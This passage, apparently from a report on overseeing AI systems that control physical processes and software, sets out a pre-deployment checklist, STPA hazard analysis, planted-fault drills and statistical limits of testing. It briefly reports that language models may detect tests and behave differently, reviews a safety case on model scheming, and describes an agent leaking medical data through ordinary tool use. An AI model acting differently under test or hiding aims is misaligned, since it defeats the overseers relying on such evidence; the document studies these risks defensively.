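All three texts on AI call for people to be able to intervene and for organisations to keep records, but they differ on how much an AI system may do alone. An AI system that sets chlorine doses while an operator watches could meet Article 14, but CISA and its partners would want limits on its active control.

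CISA and its partners advise strongly against using language models for safety decisions in operational technology. But the AI Act doesn't rule out any type of model for this purpose, so a provider could use a language model in a safety component if the finished system met all the requirements.

None of the three specifies how many errors an overseer has to catch. In process safety, HSE has for years let companies claim at most a tenfold risk reduction for an operator who responds to an ordinary alarm. Without a similar limit in the rules on AI, a company can name an overseer and treat the remaining risk as dealt with.

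### Do oversight duties protect people or companies?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms and argues that such duties can do harm. The policies depend on people catching an algorithm's mistakes, but experiments show that people are generally bad at this. Green argues that the promise of oversight nevertheless makes flawed algorithms look acceptable, so governments adopt tools they should have rejected. When a tool then causes harm, he argues, the agency and the supplier can blame the person who was supposed to be in control.

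A 2016 Wisconsin case illustrates the second step. The state's supreme court let judges consider a commercial risk score when sentencing, although the company kept its method secret. The court reasoned partly that judges could disregard the score. It also required written warnings about the score's limits, but it had no evidence that judges would use the score well after reading them.

The wording of Article 14 gives Green's argument some support. Oversight is meant to reduce risks "in particular where such risks persist" after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The overseer is therefore left with the problems that the engineers couldn't solve, which are likely to be the hardest to catch.

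The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the third step in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person absorbs the blame, protecting the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot switched itself off, leaving the pilots to fly by hand in a confusing situation. Public discussion focused more on their mistakes than on how automation had reduced their practice at flying by hand.

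The Uber crash in Tempe partly fits the pattern. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. However, she had been streaming a television show when she should have been watching the road, so she deserved some of the blame. Elish's idea is a good reason to look beyond the nearest person, but it doesn't show how much blame that person deserves.

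The AI Act partly addresses Elish's concern, because its duties and fines fall on companies and not on the individual overseer. An operator without training or authority could argue that their employer had broken Article 26. The cyber security agencies' advice is riskier for operators. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to assign responsibility for an agent's errors clearly, and a company could do that by naming a junior operator. The American market access rule makes it harder to shift responsibility onto junior staff, because the chief executive has to sign.

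Defenders of oversight duties can also reply that Green's evidence counts only against untested oversight. Pilots who follow collision warnings and radiologists in Swedish screening have good records. Most of the policies Green examined concern decisions about people, such as prison sentences or welfare payments, where nobody may ever learn the right answer. By contrast, a second sensor can show within minutes whether a chlorine dose was wrong.

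Green would keep oversight, but he proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. The two sides therefore largely agree that a good duty would require proof that the overseers can do the job.

A regulator could put a number on such a duty, for example by requiring operators to catch at least 9 in 10 dangerous doses. To test this, a utility could plant 29 faults at random over several months and pass only if the operators caught all of them. A team that catches fewer than 9 in 10 would pass less than 5% of the time, because 0.9 multiplied by itself 29 times is 0.047. The testers in Anthropic's experiment, who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, would almost certainly fail.

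This kind of duty has its own problems. Planted faults can't represent failures that nobody has thought of, and companies may train staff to recognise the tests. A small utility might also struggle to run 29 realistic tests. But unlike a job description, even an imperfect test could reveal that an overseer catches almost nothing.

The law would also have to specify what happens after a failed test. Green's approach would keep the algorithm out of use. A less drastic rule would follow process safety and not count the overseer as a safeguard. The company could still run the system, but only if hard limits and other technical layers made it safe enough without the overseer.

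## What should be checked before the connection is made?

Several weaknesses in the earlier cases existed long before anything went wrong. PocketOS's token could already delete the live database, and no software enforced Knight Capital's $2 million limit. A simple test would probably have revealed either one. The checklist below is for running such tests before an AI system gets control of anything. It draws on the incidents, experiments and guidance described so far, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

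### Thirteen things to check

| Item | Evidence that counts as a pass |
|---|---|
| 1. Need | A written comparison with at least one simpler option, using measured costs and errors |
| 2. Hazards | A list of unsafe actions and the safeguard against each, reviewed by someone who runs the process |
| 3. Access | A list, taken from the live system, of everything the AI system's logins can do, and failed attempts to go beyond it |
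| 4. Hard limits | The equipment rejects forbidden commands sent from the AI system's own account |
| 5. Independence | A list of the sensors, networks, accounts and people behind each layer, with at least two layers against each severe harm that share none of them |
| 6. Approval gates | Testers try every route to each restricted action, and nothing happens until a person consents |
| 7. Overseers | Named people with enough time and authority, who reach a set detection rate in drills |
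| 8. Monitoring | A planted fault sets off an alarm that reaches someone while they can still act |
| 9. Stopping | A timed test stops every route by which the system can act and leaves the process in a safe state |
| 10. Recovery | Staff restore a full backup, or run the process without AI for a whole shift |
| 11. Testing | Enough realistic trials to support the claimed failure rate, plus evidence from the design |
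| 12. Staged launch | Written stages, each with its own limits and the results needed to move on |
| 13. Withdrawal | Written conditions for disconnecting the system, a person who can do it without asking, and an expiry date |

Checking for a simpler option first can save work, because if one solves the problem, nobody has to go through the other twelve items. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that dropping a low-value task may be less risky than giving it to an agent. For example, the online shop could let customers correct their own addresses.

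Most of the evidence comes from tests that people have run, because it is easy to write a document saying a safeguard exists. For example, the check on backups passes only if someone tries to delete one from the agent's account and fails, even if a policy already forbids deleting them.

The organisation sometimes has to return to an earlier item after working on a later one. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a fire suppression system in an aircraft's electronics bay. The system removes one hazard but can itself fail in dangerous ways. Engineers should therefore update the list of hazards whenever they add a safeguard.

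Someone who didn't build the system should judge the results. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on Google DeepMind's published argument that one of its models was unable to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. They found that the argument didn't define severe harm or make clear whether the system included tools and memory. A small utility can't spend four person-months on a review, but an engineer from another plant could check for the same gaps in a day or two.

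### Looking for unsafe actions with STPA

Bloomfield and Rushby consider hazard analysis one of the most difficult and failure-prone steps in building a critical system. Engineers traditionally look for parts that could break, but System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) also covers accidents in which every part works as designed.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a case from Washington state. A car rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Nothing had broken, but the device disabled cars that were being carried on ferries, and they blocked the ferries until tow trucks arrived.

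Thomas (2020) divides the method into four steps. At the water works, they would look like this:

1. Define the losses and hazards. The loss is that people fall ill. The hazards are less than 0.5 or more than 4 milligrams of chlorine per litre in the tank.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who controls what and what information comes back. The operator supervises the AI system, which sends doses to the pump's controller. Sensors report the flow, the chlorine level and how muddy the water is.
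3. For each command, find the situations in which it would be unsafe.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe command.

The third step is the core of the method. Leveson and Thomas list four ways a control action can be unsafe. The table applies them to one action, the AI system raising the dose.

| How the action is unsafe | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The system doesn't take it | The dose stays at 1.5 when the river turns muddy | Too little chlorine |
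| The system takes it | The dose rises when the tank is already close to 4 | Too much chlorine |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The dose rises two hours after the muddy water arrives | Too little chlorine |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The dose stays high after the river clears | Too much chlorine |

Each entry has to include the situation, because raising the dose is dangerous only in some circumstances.

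The problem in the first row comes from the monitor's formula, which ignores muddy water. The hard limits don't help, because a dose of 1.5 is within the permitted range. Only the separate chlorine alarm would catch the problem, after the chlorine level had started to fall. The engineers could therefore have the pump's controller enforce a rule that the dose must rise within ten minutes when the water gets muddier than a set level.

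In the fourth step, they would look for reasons the dose might not rise. Dirt might cover the sensor that measures muddiness, the model's training data might not include such a flood, or an operator might have set a fixed dose by hand and forgotten about it. A second sensor would help with the first cause but not the other two.

Analysts should list an unsafe action even if a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may fail or not be enough. Safeguards can also contribute to accidents. Airliners have thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust to slow the plane after landing, and an interlock that keeps them off until the wheels carry weight. Leveson and Thomas describe a plane that touched down so softly in Moscow in 2012 that the interlock didn't register the landing. The pilots increased engine power, expecting this to slow the plane, but it sped up and hit an embankment.

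According to Leveson and Thomas, comparisons with older methods showed that STPA found all the same causes of accidents and many more, at a lower cost. They developed and teach the method, so they aren't neutral judges. STPA helps engineers find initiating events and missing layers, but it doesn't produce probabilities, so they still need the earlier multiplication to estimate how often an accident would happen.

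### STPA for an AI agent

Listing the control actions of a coding agent is harder because it can write almost any command. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) therefore start from the people affected. They ask what each person values and treat its opposite as a loss. In their example, a user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease to a calendar managed by an agent that resolves clashes. The agent moves a work meeting and e-mails a colleague the reason. Reading the calendar and sending e-mail are both normal uses of the agent's tools, but together they reveal private medical information.

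The next step is to turn each requirement into a rule that separate software checks before every tool call. Doshi and colleagues sort the rules into four groups, which could look like this at the online shop:

- Blocked: customer data may not go into any tool that sends information outside the company.
- Required: after every code change, the agent must run the tests.
- Allowed: the agent may read code without approval.
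- Confirmed: a person must approve any change to many orders.

Doshi and colleagues tested the idea on a mathematical model of the calendar agent. The analysis software quickly found sequences of actions that leaked private data when the model had no rules. After rules were added, it found none among the sequences it checked, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. They had not yet built the software that would enforce the rules on a real agent. The method also depends on correct labels, because a rule about private data can't protect a customer's address if someone has labelled it as public.

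A language model could draft the list of hazards, which would save a lot of work. But *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) points out that such a tool needs its own hazard analysis, because someone could tamper with the plant description to steer the results, or the tool could send out a report that still contains errors. The tool should also use a different model from the agent, so that the two are less likely to share blind spots.

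### Drills with planted faults

Drills can test the overseers, monitoring, stop controls and recovery plan together. In a fault injection drill, testers introduce a fault and time the response.

Engineers at the water works might run a drill, first fixing the pump at its known safe dose. Without telling the operator when, they then switch the screen to simulated readings that show the AI system stuck at a dose of 5 and chlorine building up in the tank. They record when the alarm sounds, when the operator responds and when the pump would have reached a safe dose. A second operator watches the real readings in case something goes wrong during the drill.

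As with drivers taking over a car, the slowest response matters more than the average. Suppose the operators take between 18 and 41 minutes to respond, with an average of 24. In the earlier example, an alarm at 3.5 milligrams left about 100 minutes, so even the slowest operator would respond in time. An alarm at 3.9 left only about 25 minutes, which is just enough for the average response, but the slowest operator would be about 16 minutes late.

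These drills are stricter than the card drills at the three chemical companies, because the operator has to notice the alarm first. Some drills should leave the alarm silent, so the operator can find the fault only by comparing readings.

Engineers can use the same approach to look for shared weaknesses. They disconnect one sensor, network link or account at a time and record which layers stop working. They should also feed in false readings, because a layer may respond correctly to a dead sensor but still act on a wrong reading. At the water works, a false flow reading would show that the limit and the trip depend on the same meter. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a version of this, called chaos testing, for agents.

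The Binance theft showed that the stop control needs a drill for every route. The Australian Government requires its agencies to set minimum technical requirements for an agent's kill switch at the design stage. The online shop should test whether cancelling the agent's login also ends commands already running and stops any other agents the agent has started.

### How many clean trials are enough?

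If an AI system passes every test, its failure rate could still be well above zero. Suppose it fails a fraction p of the time and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials in a row all succeed is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this chance is 5%. A system with a higher failure rate would probably have failed at least once. When n is large, the bound is close to

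3 ÷ n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The 29 planted faults in the earlier example of a legal test come from the same calculation.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at 288 doses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | About a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | About 10 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | Almost 3 years |

At 288 doses a day, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 means two dangerous doses a week. The original calculation for the water works used a figure of two a year. To support that figure, the system would have to run for about a year and a half without a dangerous dose.

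In practice, even these numbers are optimistic. A river changes slowly, so the doses on a dry afternoon are almost the same trial repeated many times. If muddy floods come five times a year, a ten-day test will probably include none of them, even though the dose matters most on those days. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7 ÷ n. If engineers then change the model to fix the fault, they have to restart the count because the earlier trials tested a different system.

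Recent language models also show signs of detecting when they are being tested and may behave differently then, so a clean test record is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

Testing alone would take far too long to show that the most serious harms are rare enough. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a target of less than one critical failure in a billion hours. Showing this by testing would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years on one machine. Engineers of conventional critical systems rely instead on a detailed understanding of how the software works. Nobody has that understanding of large learned models, and Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that testing them from the outside gives very low confidence. Evidence based on understanding the design therefore has to come from the parts around the model, such as a verified guard or a pump too small to deliver a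 dangerous dose.

Separate layers also reduce the amount of testing. It takes about 3 million trials without a failure to show directly that a whole system fails less than once in a million demands. It takes only about 300 to show that one layer fails less than once in 100 demands, so engineers could test three such layers with about 900 trials. But they can multiply the three failure rates only if the layers are independent. Testing independence directly would again take millions of trials, so they have to establish it from the design.

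### Shadow mode and a staged launch

In shadow mode, an AI system receives live data and makes decisions that are recorded but not carried out. At the water works, it would calculate a dose every five minutes while the operator or the conventional controller continued to run the pump. Engineers can then compare the doses and investigate large differences. The operator isn't always right, so they should use laboratory results to judge which dose was closer to the right one.

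Shadow mode provides realistic trials without risk to the public, but it leaves out the effects of the system's own actions. If the AI system would have chosen a dose of 3 but the pump delivers 2, the next readings reflect the dose of 2. An error that builds up over several hours may therefore never appear. Shadow mode also doesn't test the overseers, because the system takes no actions for them to stop.

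Checking proposed commands without running them works less well for a coding agent, because it needs the result of each command to choose the next one sensibly. The company can instead run the commands on a fresh copy of the database and check what they would have done to the real one.

After shadow mode, the organisation can give the system more autonomy in stages. A plan for the water works might look like this (the figures are invented):

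| Stage | What the AI system may do | Results needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Record a dose every five minutes | Six months, including at least three spells of muddy water, with no dangerous dose |
| Approval | Propose one dose an hour for the operator to accept or refuse | Three months with no dangerous proposal, and operators who refuse all 29 planted ones |
| Narrow control | Set doses between 1.5 and 2.5 by itself, except in muddy water | Six months in which the tank stays within its range and every drill finishes in time |
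| Full control | Use the whole permitted range | A repeat of the checklist every year |

Six months of shadow mode would produce about 52,000 doses. If none is dangerous, the upper bound on the rate of dangerous doses would be about 1 in 17,000 if the doses were independent. They aren't, so the actual bound is higher.

After three months of sensible proposals in the approval stage, operators may get used to accepting whatever the system proposes, just before they have to supervise it acting alone. The planted proposals help to detect this, and a water works whose operators miss some of them should not move to the next stage.

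The organisation should move the system to the next stage only when the results justify it, whatever date the project plan gives. It also needs rules for returning to an earlier stage. At the water works, the system might move back if the guard blocks more than two doses in a week, an operator fails a drill, or someone replaces a sensor. A new version of the model should start again in shadow mode.

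Some conditions should end the connection altogether, such as a dangerous dose that reached the tank without setting off an alarm. The person on shift should be able to disconnect the system without asking a manager or justifying the decision first. Permission to connect should also expire on a fixed date unless someone renews it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* similarly recommends that developers who argue that a model is safe state how long the argument is valid and what behaviour would show that it no longer holds.

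### Do checklists work?

The best-known evidence on safety checklists comes from surgery. *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009) tested a 19-item list from the World Health Organization in eight hospitals in eight countries. The items included confirming that the team had the right patient and the right operation. The hospitals recorded results for about 3,700 patients before they introduced the list and about 4,000 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11.0% to 7.0%.

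Thousands of hospitals adopted the checklist, and the Canadian province of Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals before and after they adopted a checklist. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither difference was statistically significant. The results are compatible with a fall of up to 20% in the odds of death, so the checklist may have helped somewhat, but they rule out anything like the earlier halving.

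One explanation is that many teams ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Ontario didn't require team training, yet hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations from mid-2010. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* reports on an editorial that questioned such figures. In interviews for *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*, several hospital staff said colleagues marked checklists as complete when they weren't. *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, a review of 26 studies, found that teams started the checklist in over 90% of operations but often skipped the last part.

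The 2009 study may also have overstated the benefit. Staff may have worked more carefully because they knew researchers were watching, and surgery was getting safer anyway. Hospitals where deaths fell are more likely to publish their results.

A Dutch study shows how hard it is to tell these explanations apart. Teams fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations. Compared with the period before the checklist was introduced, the odds of death were 77% lower for patients whose teams fully completed it, but 57% higher for patients whose teams didn't complete it. Introducing the checklist is very unlikely to have caused that increase. Teams probably skipped it more often when a patient was already in serious danger, which would also make completing it look more beneficial than it was.

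Researchers debated this in *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (Urbach, Dimick and colleagues, 2019). Alex Haynes, who led the 2009 study, and Atul Gawande argued that a checklist's effect depends on how hospitals introduce it. In Scotland, where hospitals had careful support, deaths after surgery fell by 39%, with no such change among other patients. In South Carolina, they fell by 22% at hospitals that completed a programme of coaching and team training. Urbach and Dimick replied that deaths across South Carolina did not change, and that hospitals able to finish such a programme probably differ from the rest in other ways. The only randomised trial they knew of covered two hospitals and found fewer complications but no significant fall in deaths.

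Haynes and Gawande accepted that motivated teams benefit most, but argued that even those teams need a good tool. The evidence is consistent with a modest benefit when people do the checks properly, and little or none when an authority only demands a completed form.

An organisation can spend weeks checking one AI connection, while a surgical team has only a minute or two for its checklist before each operation. But a project manager with a deadline has the same reason to tick boxes without doing the checks. The checklist above therefore requires failed deletions, restored backups and timed drills. An outside reviewer could also pick two or three items at random and have the staff repeat the tests.

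### The coding agent, item by item

Suppose the online shop connects its coding agent in the easiest way. The agent's login has full access to the live database, the shop backs up the database every night, and the developer approves requests after reading the agent's own summary.

After failing most of the checklist, the shop makes some changes. The agent now works on a copy of the database that is the same size but contains invented customers. Its code reaches the live system only after a colleague approves it. (The test results are invented.)

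| Item | As first connected | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Fail: it could find the slow page without the live database | Pass: it has no live login, and the copy is large enough to reproduce the problem |
| Hazards | Fail: nobody had made a list | Pass: the administrator reviewed a list that includes new code deleting orders |
| Access | Fail: the login could delete any table | Pass: attempts to reach the live database from the agent's machine failed |
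| Hard limits | Fail: in a cancelled trial run, the database accepted the deletion of 40,000 orders | Pass: the database rejected mass deletions by the shop's own software |
| Independence | Fail: the agent's login could delete the backups too | Pass: the live database and the backups use separate accounts that the agent can't reach |
| Approval gates | Fail: a script could run commands that the developer never saw | Pass: every attempt to release unapproved code failed |
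| Overseers | Fail: nobody had tested the developer | Fail: the colleague caught 12 of 20 planted faults, and the shop had required 16 |
| Monitoring | Fail: staff read the logs the next morning | Pass: a planted fall in orders set off an alarm within four minutes |
| Stopping | Pass: an administrator cancelled the login and ended all running commands in two minutes | Pass: staff also withdrew a faulty release in six minutes |
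| Recovery | Fail: nobody had ever restored a backup | Pass: staff restored the database in three hours and lost five minutes of orders |
| Testing | Fail: 400 clean tasks can't rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 | Fail: the shop still has only 400 |
| Staged launch | Fail: the agent had full access on its first day | Pass: new code goes to 1% of customers first, with written results needed to extend it |
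| Withdrawal | Fail: nobody had set any conditions | Pass: any administrator can disconnect the agent, and its permission expires after six months |

The shop should not have made the connection in the first version, which passes only one item. Even that pass has little value, because a stop that takes two minutes can't prevent a deletion that takes less than a second.

The second version passes eleven items and fails two. Which two it fails matters more than the number it passes, because the shop can't count the colleague or the agent's test record as protection. It therefore has to check whether the remaining layers are enough for each hazard. They probably are for deleted orders, because the database blocks mass deletions, a fault would affect few customers at first, and staff have shown that they can restore the data.

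Releasing changes to a few customers first and keeping backups aren't enough to protect customer data. A faulty release could expose the addresses of 1% of customers before anyone withdrew it, and no backup can make them private again. Until the shop has a reviewer who passes the drills or a technical block on such leaks, it should keep the agent away from code that handles customers' personal details.
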